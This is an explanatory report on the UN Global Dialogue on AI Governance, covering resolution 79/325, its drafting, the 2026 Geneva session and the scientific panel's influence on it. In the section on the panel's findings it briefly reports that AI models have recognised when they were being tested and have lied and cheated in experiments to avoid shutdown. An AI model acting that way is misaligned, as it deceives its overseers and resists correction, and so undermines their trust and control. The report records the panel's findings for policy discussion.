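# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its link to the scientific panel

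## Where the Dialogue came from and what its mandate says

The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance ("the Dialogue") is a yearly United Nations meeting at which governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers, civil society groups and technical bodies. UN documents call these non-government participants "stakeholders". The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

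The same resolution created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"). Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Their reports must be "non-prescriptive", meaning relevant to policy choices without recommending any. The Dialogue is for discussing policy and does no research. Its only fixed link to the Panel is that the experts present their annual report there.

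### From proposal to resolution

The ideas for the Dialogue and the scientific panel both go back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group the UN formed in October 2023. The group's complaint was largely about who gets to take part in AI governance. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The figure of 118 became a standard argument for the Dialogue, and the UN used it again in the invitation to the launch. But the count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, so a country could be among the 118 and still have taken part in the UN's own work on AI.

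The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, with one session focusing more on opportunities and the other more on risks. The proposal was modelled on climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the research and governments negotiate at the UN climate conferences. Participants in the dialogue would share good practice, work towards common understandings on how to carry out governance measures, and discuss the panel's reports. Governments would also voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work.

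Much of this was dropped. The Dialogue meets once a year, and the resolution does not create an AI office or mention incident-sharing. Incident-sharing is probably the biggest loss, because it was the only task that would have given participants new facts as well as each other's positions.

Later in September 2024, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact they committed to creating both the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and left the terms to be worked out in New York. Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, gave that job to ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co facilitators in the consultations* (2025).

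The negotiations ran for about eight months. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) starts with a first consultation on 17 January 2025 and three weeks in February for written submissions from organisations. A "zero draft" followed on 19 March, then four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. With the fourth, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) tried to settle the text through a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government evidently objected, since a fifth revision dated 1 August appears in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025), and the text that the Assembly adopted differs from the fourth revision on a point of substance.

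The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. UN officials describe this as consensus, which is accurate only in the sense that no government asked for a vote. An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), shows that the agreement was qualified. Argentina dissociated itself from the entire text, and the United States from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, called the process tougher than expected and the result not entirely satisfying. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and warned other delegations not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a readiness to give up its priorities.

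### The mandate, clause by clause

The full name of resolution 79/325 begins with the words "terms of reference and modalities", and most of it is just that. In paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly sets up the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and exchanging best practices and lessons learned. The stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close the digital divides between and within countries. The paragraph then lists seven topics:

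1. the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
2. capacity gaps, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it;
3. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
4. the interoperability of governance approaches, which roughly means whether one country's rules can work alongside another's;
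5. human rights;
6. transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, in line with international law;
7. open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The word "including" introduces the list of topics, so the list is open-ended, and it does not rank the topics. Development is the Dialogue's purpose and safety is one of the seven topics listed, so the Dialogue is not primarily a safety forum.

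Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Each session must include the presentation of the Panel's report, thematic discussions, and a plenary meeting that is open to stakeholders and has a segment for high-level government representatives. For the first two sessions, the Assembly chose the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in 2026 and a UN forum on science, technology and innovation in 2027.

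Two Co-Chairs lead each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The President of the General Assembly appoints them. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Choosing the topics gives them more influence than their title suggests, because the list of possible topics is open-ended and the meeting lasts two days at most. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must also seek "common understandings" among governments. In its 2027 review of the Compact, the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the scientific panel continue.

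The funding provisions are limited. Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", which means using what UN agencies already have. Paragraph 11 encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which have to be public, and mentions travel support for participants from developing countries. Earlier drafts went further. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, mentions a request that the Secretary-General set up a secretariat. The first revision named ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office as supporting bodies, but negotiators removed those names in the second, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

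Just before the resolution was adopted, a Secretariat official estimated that it would cost $12,800 in 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, as well as further meeting costs that the Secretariat could not yet estimate, and the official added that the work would depend on the UN having enough cash. This matters for the argument from the 118 countries, because the Dialogue exists to bring in absent governments but has no guaranteed budget for doing so. At the same meeting, Iran complained that negotiators had dropped a proposal for fellowships to help developing countries take part.

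### What the resolution can oblige anyone to do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can direct the UN's own operations, but it can only make recommendations to governments, with few exceptions such as the budget. The verbs in resolution 79/325 follow this division closely. The Assembly "decides" to convene the Dialogue, "requests" the Secretary-General to support it, and "invites" its own President to appoint Co-Chairs. In the paragraph on funding, which addresses states, it uses "encourages".

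The resolution guarantees a yearly meeting that is open to every member state and has a fixed slot for the science. It does not require governments to attend, report on their AI policies, change their laws or act on the Panel's findings, and it places no duties on companies. The clause on common understandings requires the Co-Chairs to hold consultations, but no government has to agree to anything in them. Any influence beyond the meeting itself has to come from persuasion, or from governments citing agreed language in later negotiations.

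### How the text changed

The exclusion of military AI is the clearest case of a clause that became stricter during drafting. The Advisory Body had suggested that the dialogue include contributions from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on regulating AI in military systems.

By its second revision, of 4 June, the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* had the words "non-military domain" in its preamble, but only to describe the Global Digital Compact. Strictly read, they did not limit the new bodies. The third revision, of 24 June, applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The fourth revision, of 17 July, also applied it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" and replaced "focuses on" with "limited to". The final text kept that wording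 almost unchanged.

GPD, a digital rights organisation, warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025) that the limit could exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications and can affect human rights in either role. The draft did not yet impose that limit, since the second revision only described the Compact. The next two revisions added it.

It is still unclear how much the final clause excludes. The clause is in the preamble, which normally gives context and creates no duties, and it doesn't define AI "for military purposes". On a natural reading, it excludes military uses, so delegates could discuss a general-purpose model as a civilian product even if an army also uses it. But any delegation that dislikes the direction of a discussion can cite the clause, and Russia showed at the adoption that it would interpret the clause narrowly. Its representative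 said that the activities of both bodies should stay strictly outside the military field, and that other forums already cover it, above all the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons.

The provision on what the talks should produce changed back and forth much more. This account of the first revision relies on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

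| Version (2025) | Planned result | Who would lead the talks |
|---|---|---|
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt | The Co-Chairs, in years when the Dialogue meets in New York |
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact | Not specified |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, before that review | Two new co-facilitators |
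| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which stakeholders could also endorse | The co-facilitators of the review |
| Final text, 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas, reached through consultations | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |

The final version calls for more than the second revision and less than the other three. "Negotiations" became "consultations", and the promise of a declaration disappeared. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes an Assembly resolution as a contentious point in the talks, and the speeches on 26 August help explain why. The Group of 77 and China had pressed for a clear outcome, and Iran regretted the loss of a text that governments would negotiate every two years. The United States objected even to what was left, arguing that agreeing on common understandings was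 unnecessary and would hinder frank discussion. GPD had wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated by states alone, because these would sideline everyone else.

Developing countries did make gains on other topics. The second revision described the topic of capacity only as "capacity gaps". From the third revision onwards, the topic included access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The third revision also added the topic of open-source software and open models.

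### The launch in September 2025

The Assembly had asked for a launch meeting during the opening weeks of its 80th session. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, chaired the meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. (An event listing, Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), gives the date as 23 September.) The concept note, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allowed three hours. Individual delegations would get three minutes each, with an automatic microphone cut-off, and speakers from outside government would be interspersed among them. This format let speakers put their positions on record but left little room for them to respond to each other.

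UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* that the Dialogue should help to build safe and trustworthy AI systems grounded in international law and human rights, make different governance regimes work together, and encourage open innovation. He presented it as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7, two groupings of mostly rich countries, and said that every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI". He treated capacity-building, which is prominent in the resolution, as a separate pillar and promised consultations on a new global fund for it.

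Baerbock (2025) also said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* that AI was too important to leave to a privileged few. She named industry concentration, slow rulemaking and AI's energy use as the main challenges. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, told the meeting that every member state would take part in the conversation whatever its size or level of development, according to UNifeed's *UNGA80 / AI GOVERNANCE GLOBAL DIALOGUE* (2025).

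The fullest account of the companies' positions is *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for closing the capacity gaps between countries and stressed that private investment could help build AI infrastructure. Meta also argued for cooperation between governments and companies, but sided with the White House and encouraged other countries to follow the US government's AI Action Plan. The US government stayed away from the launch, having rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council the day before. CSIS describes that debate and the launch together, so it is not always clear which one a government was addressing. Across both, it found that most governments favoured cooperation, particularly on the digital divide. China backed a global framework and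 warned against letting AI governance become a game for a club of wealthy nations. Iraq, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked that the Dialogue take meaningful steps on unequal access to infrastructure and skills.

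## How a session works: Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027

### Preparing the first session

After the launch, Baerbock appointed two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as Co-Chairs. Although negotiators had removed the names of ITU and UNESCO from the resolution, the two agencies coordinated a joint secretariat for the Co-Chairs, together with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and the Secretary-General's office.

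The Co-Chairs began consultations in January 2026, holding regional, thematic and online meetings and calling for written submissions. They received more than 1,500, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups.

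Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This split is suggestive, but the question was loosely worded. It asked respondents to pick up to four of the resolution's seven topics as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", according to the OECD's published submission (OECD, 2026). An organisation could therefore choose a topic because it was urgent or because it already worked on it, and the OECD explained its own choice by what it could contribute. The respondents were also self-selected, and about a third of them (more than 500 submissions) asked for the process to continue after July.

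### From seven topics to four clusters

The Co-Chairs kept all seven of the resolution's topics by grouping them into four thematic clusters, according to the United Nations page for the Geneva session.

| Thematic cluster | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
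| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability of governance approaches |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The cluster subtitles needed careful wording. In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the first cluster covered "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" and the third "responsible and interoperable approaches". Later versions repeat the resolution almost word for word. They restore the ethical, linguistic and technical dimensions to the first cluster and replace "responsible" with "interoperability and compatibility" in the third. Joris de Mooij of New York University writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the Co-Chairs designed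 the clusters to help keep all member states on board.

The discussions lost depth as a result. Safety shared a two-hour slot with interoperability, and the draft note scheduled the safety and human rights discussions at the same time on the second morning, so a delegation with one expert would have had to choose between them. Each discussion had its own two co-chairs, one a government representative at the level of minister or similar and one from outside government. The co-chairs for the safety cluster were Costa Rica's technology minister and Rebecca Finlay. According to a United Nations transcript, Finlay reminded the room of Guterres's call the day before for common baselines for the most advanced systems.

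### Two days in Geneva

The first day began with the opening ceremony and the presentation of the Panel's report. The draft note had placed the report after the first round of speeches, but under the new order ministers heard the science before they spoke. Two hours of government statements followed, then an open-floor session for stakeholders. The first two thematic discussions took place that afternoon, and the other two the next morning. The second afternoon included more government statements, a plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues" that mixed governments and stakeholders, and the closing ceremony.

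Individual countries had three minutes each, and leaders and groups of countries had five, after which the microphone switched off. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day, shows that this cut off the Group of 77 and China partway through the last of its four proposals. The two government segments were scheduled for a total of three and a half hours, enough for 70 three-minute speeches without pauses. Some delegations spoke in the closing plenary, and others could send their statements by email. López said at the end that she hoped for more time to hear all the speakers.

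Sources differ on attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The United Nations' current page for the Dialogue also gives 163 delegations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries.

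The most likely explanation is that the higher figures count everyone who registered. In his closing speech, recorded in the United Nations' transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants, so the lower figures are probably closer to the number who attended.

The turnout in Geneva supports the main argument for creating the Dialogue. With 163 delegations present, about 30 of the UN's 193 members were absent. Even if all of them were among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, close to 90 of those 118 attended. Guterres still exaggerated when he said in his opening speech that 193 nations were stepping through the door together.

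He also used that speech to name four priorities:

- **Safety.** Governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for testing them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies: child-specific safety tests with independent oversight before release, no sexual images of children, and a handover to human help when a child is in distress.
- **Human rights.** Machines may inform high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but humans must make them and answer for them.
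- **Capacity.** More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, and he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.
- **Transparency.** Major AI companies should publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and run all their data centres on renewable power by 2030.

Guterres aimed much of this at companies. He also demanded a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, raised military AI too, and argued for binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. The chair stopped neither of them, so the exclusion of military AI was looser in practice, at least for speeches, than Russia had wanted when the Assembly adopted the resolution.

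UN agencies also used the meeting to report on their own work. In a separate UN review of digital policy, governments had asked them to map what they offer on AI capacity-building and present the results at the Dialogue. The agencies found 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 that involved more than one body. They also launched a modest new section of an online directory, which governments can use to look up training and fellowships without waiting for an international agreement.

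### What governments asked for

The Group of 77 and China, for which Uruguay spoke, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group asked for capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, voluntary ways to finance it, a Dialogue that connects discussion with implementation, and better coordination within the UN.

The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) starts instead from an approach "grounded in international human rights law". In it, Roberto Viola of the European Commission emphasized harms to children, warned of a race to the bottom in which technology advances at any cost, and insisted that the Panel must work free of outside pressure. The EU would measure success by greater clarity about opportunities and challenges and by participants' willingness to keep working together. This is a much less demanding standard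 than the practical outcomes that the bloc of developing countries asked for.

Three scholars writing on EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, or the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a coalition that China supports and for which Zambia spoke. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides countries.

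That is true of the collective statements but too strong as a description of the countries behind them. Uruguay's representative read out the Group of 77's text, but Uruguay also endorsed human rights law in its own name. Botswana, Eswatini, Guatemala and Qatar, all members of the group, called for respect for human rights in their national speeches. A joint text includes only what all members will accept, so the omission is weak evidence of what most of them think. It still matters for 2027 because the group is likely to negotiate as a bloc. Countries may also agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Eswatini, for instance, paired human rights with respect for "different normative traditions", a phrase that governments can interpret broadly.

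The scholars see more hope in universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it. Several developing countries had already called for more than access. Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that access alone is not inclusion, and that Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but have attracted only 1% of global investment in AI. Lesotho and the Group of 77 and China also said that access is not enough without the ability to shape the technology. Kenya asked for affordable computing power, representative datasets and fair financing.

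Hardly anyone in Geneva argued against building capacity, but it is still unclear who will pay for it. Viola spoke of the EU's investments in European supercomputers and offered to share its experience, but in his speech he offered no money for supercomputers elsewhere.

Governments were further apart on a few other matters:

- **Rules.** Eswatini wanted rules that can be audited and enforced, and said that voluntary principles were not enough. Cambodia said governance should enable AI's potential and not constrain it. Costa Rica and Kenya both supported interoperability on condition that it did not mean identical laws.
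- **Trade and technology controls.** The Group of Friends urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that breach international law, a phrase governments normally use about sanctions and export controls. Russia complained that the makers of chips, cloud services and models restrict access, and offered to help other countries build models suited to their own cultures.
- **The UN's role.** China called the UN the primary channel for AI governance and promoted its open-source models as a shared asset. Portugal wanted the UN, the OECD, the EU and others each to contribute according to their mandates.

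Cambodia also proposed closer cooperation on monitoring AI incidents so that countries could learn from one another, and the EU spoke of timely information-sharing across borders. These suggestions are close to the Advisory Body's idea of incident-sharing, which the resolution left out. The Dialogue's mandate does not prevent governments from reviving that idea if enough of them want to.

### The Co-Chairs' summary

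López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the session. It runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments did not negotiate the text. The Co-Chairs describe four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

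1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life cycle of AI systems.
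4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

The obvious gap in the four areas is the safety of AI systems, which appears only in the reference to children and a general mention of risks. Safety was part of the third thematic cluster, it was Guterres's first priority, and most groups outside government had ranked it first in the consultations. Tammsaar said in his closing speech that the safety discussion had turned to a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. The third cluster's other topic, interoperability, is in the fourth area.

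The list also contains none of the prohibitions that civil society groups had requested. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, these included bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

Child protection is the most specific item on the list, and the EU, France, Eswatini, Romania and Guterres all raised it in their speeches. UNESCO said it was beginning work on a possible new international instrument to protect children and young people.

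Alongside the convergence, the Co-Chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In other words, governments still disagree on what to govern, what to do first and which bodies should do it. The four areas are broad enough to be compatible with almost any answer to these questions.

### New York and the 2027 review

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. ODET takes over coordinating the secretariat. The Co-Chairs have 199 days from their appointment until the Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May 2027. Tammsaar said the Geneva team had worked for 249 days.

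They also have a harder job, because paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325 requires them to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence ...". López and Tammsaar didn't need anyone's consent for their summary, so they could list human rights as an area of convergence even though the largest bloc's statement had left the subject out, and they could write that views differed where governments disagreed. Governments must accept the wording of common understandings. UN consultations of this kind normally work by consensus, so a few determined delegations can weaken or block a sentence. The United States had already told the Assembly that the exercise was unnecessary.

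Having to agree on priority areas adds to the difficulty. The four clusters kept all seven topics, but setting priorities means leaving some out or ranking them lower. The consultations are also intergovernmental. If the 2026 submissions are any guide, the groups most likely to put safety first will not be among those agreeing on the text, and governments will put capacity-building first. Safety would then depend on governments such as Spain, which called in Geneva for independent evaluation and shared standards. It could also be covered as part of capacity-building. Although the Group of Friends emphasizes development and sovereignty, it proposed that countries share risk assessment tools and safety testing data.

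The easiest text to agree on would repeat the four areas of convergence. De Mooij sees this as the basic problem of a universal forum, because the membership that makes it legitimate also makes it hard for governments to go beyond what all of them already accept. When Tammsaar closed the Geneva session, he asked participants to come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles, but the resolution does not require any commitments. A short agreement on testing AI products for children, or on incident reports, would probably be worth more than a long one on all seven topics, because someone could later check whether governments had acted on it.

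Few details are public about how Williams and Cha will proceed. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they were still shaping a roadmap in mid-November 2026. The United Nations page for the Dialogue lists the two days in May but no dates for consultations. The consultations for Geneva began about six months before that session, and they did not have to end in an agreed text.

The common understandings then go as input to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly plans to hold in September 2027, at the start of its 82nd session. The Assembly can adopt, rewrite or ignore them. Even if it adopted them in a resolution, they would not be binding, but governments would have accepted them a second time.

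The Assembly may also use the review to end the Dialogue, but that looks unlikely because the Group of 77 and China has a majority of the seats and wants the Dialogue to do more. The New York session will probably affect the terms on which the Dialogue continues, such as its funding and the kind of outcome it may negotiate, more than whether it continues. This puts Williams and Cha in an awkward position, since an ambitious text could fail four months before the review, while a vague one would give governments little reason to expand the mandate.

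## How the scientific panel's reports reach the Dialogue

### The formal link

The Panel presents an annual report at the Dialogue. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 also provides for up to two exchanges a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs, in which governments can give their views. The Panel can add thematic briefs (papers on single topics) as it sees fit.

The resolution sets no procedure for what happens after the presentation. Governments do not have to respond to a finding, and the Co-Chairs do not have to mention it in their summary.

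Under paragraph 8, on the common understandings, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders", but the paragraph does not mention the Panel's reports. A finding that López and Tammsaar left out of their summary therefore has no clear standing in the consultations for New York, although any government can raise it. Paragraph 9 encourages UN agencies to consider the Panel's work, but only when they help countries build AI capacity.

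### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so after their appointment. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026).

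The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but it had to vote on the members. In February 2026 it approved Guterres's list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

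### A report in three months

The new members had about five months until Geneva and did most of the work in the last three. Bengio described the process to the Assembly on 19 June, according to an automatic transcript of the *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (United Nations, 2026). The members met in person in Madrid in April and agreed on the structure. They divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read each other's drafts and attend each other's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. Ressa later said the writing took about six weeks.

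Because of the deadline, the members called the report preliminary and did not try to cover everything. Bengio said the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

The timing also weakened the link to the Dialogue. The first such exchange, on 19 June, took place before the report was public, so governments could comment on the Panel's methods but say little about its findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Written submissions for Geneva had closed on 30 April, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so none of the 1,532 could respond to the report. The Co-Chairs had also settled the four thematic clusters without it.

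### What the Panel found

The central warning on the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The evidence on capabilities includes GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, on which the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. One study found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

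The Panel gave several reasons why safety testing lags behind. Companies design most of the tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Some can recognise when they are being tested, and models have lied and cheated in experiments to avoid a shutdown. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, will follow their instructions. By the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late for governments to act, a problem the Panel described as an "evidence dilemma".

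Other findings concern who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13, and 91% of notable models came from private companies. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel concluded that the "AI divide" between countries is a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in access to it. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can have access to AI but lack control over standards, safeguards and how well the technology suits local needs.

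As evidence for this, the Panel repeated the figure of 118 countries left out of major discussions on AI governance. It did not test the figure, which it credited to the UN's trade and development agency, but the number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count.

### The presentation on 6 July

Bengio and Ressa opened the presentation, and seven members followed, one for each working group. Bengio told the ministers that AI showed no sign of slowing down. Ressa described three cases, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and attackers could use the same skill. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he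 call for help.

Neither Bengio nor Ressa offered recommendations. Bengio told the delegates that policy was their role, and Ressa said that telling companies what to do was outside the Panel's mandate. According to the report, keeping the findings purely scientific should also make them comparable across regions and help them survive changes of government.

In practice the distinction was less clear. Bengio said, as a personal opinion, that the current path was "seriously dangerous" and that member states needed to wake up. Balaraman Ravindran, who spoke for the group on security, called for coordinated international standards. The report lists national AI safety institutes among measures that "may help". It comes close to endorsing a pending UN proposal by also listing the Global Fund for AI, which Guterres wants governments to finance.

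### Two findings traced into the Co-Chairs' summary

The finding on the AI divide closely matches the first two areas of convergence. In the wording that UN ODET reproduces, López and Tammsaar call for "capacity, not access alone" and link gaps in capacity to a country's ability to develop and govern AI. CADE also identified the move beyond access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as a theme of the full summary. The Panel had used nearly the same terms in July.

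But governments held this view before the Panel published anything. They had ranked capacity-building first in submissions that closed two months earlier. By May, a United Nations page already listed "Bridging AI divides" as a proposed cluster, with capacity-building in its subtitle. *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reports that experts at an event before the Geneva session went further, saying that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build.

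The match is therefore poor evidence of the Panel's influence. Its members and the delegates had probably drawn on the same long-running argument. The Panel may have supplied some of the wording, and delegates could cite its numbers, but the Co-Chairs would very likely have reached the same conclusion without the Panel.

The finding on safeguards is a better test, because governments had not put safety first. Delegates certainly heard the finding. Guterres told the opening ceremony that the science carried three warnings, about speed, power and truth. The first was that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands are not ready for machines that decide. The next day Finlay, a co-chair of the safety discussion, recalled both Ressa's presentation and Guterres's speech, according to a United Nations transcript.

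The four areas of convergence do not include the finding and hardly mention safety. They also do not cover independent testing or the companies' control over safety data. Finlay (2026) returned to the subject in September, after the summary had appeared, and argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for addressing the risks already exists.

The Panel may still have had an effect, because the Co-Chairs were listing points on which views converged, and a report can change many minds without producing agreement. The Center on International Cooperation noted in September that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. Governments also have different interests in the two findings, since most countries would gain from more investment in capacity, while stricter safeguards would mainly bind a few companies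 and the governments that host them. The evidence covers only two findings and one session, and it shows at most that the Co-Chairs' list included the Panel's work where governments already agreed with it.

The New York meeting will provide stronger evidence of whether the panel influences the Dialogue. If governments began with other priorities but the common understandings include independent testing, it will be much harder to attribute the match with the panel's report to views they already held.

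### The comparison with the climate panel

The AI panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have a much smaller role in the AI panel's work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, compares the two panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
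| Choice of questions | Governments help to define them | Members choose them within the mandate |
| Approval of the summary for policymakers | Governments, line by line | No government approval |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Main political use | Negotiations under the UN climate treaty | Discussion at the Dialogue |

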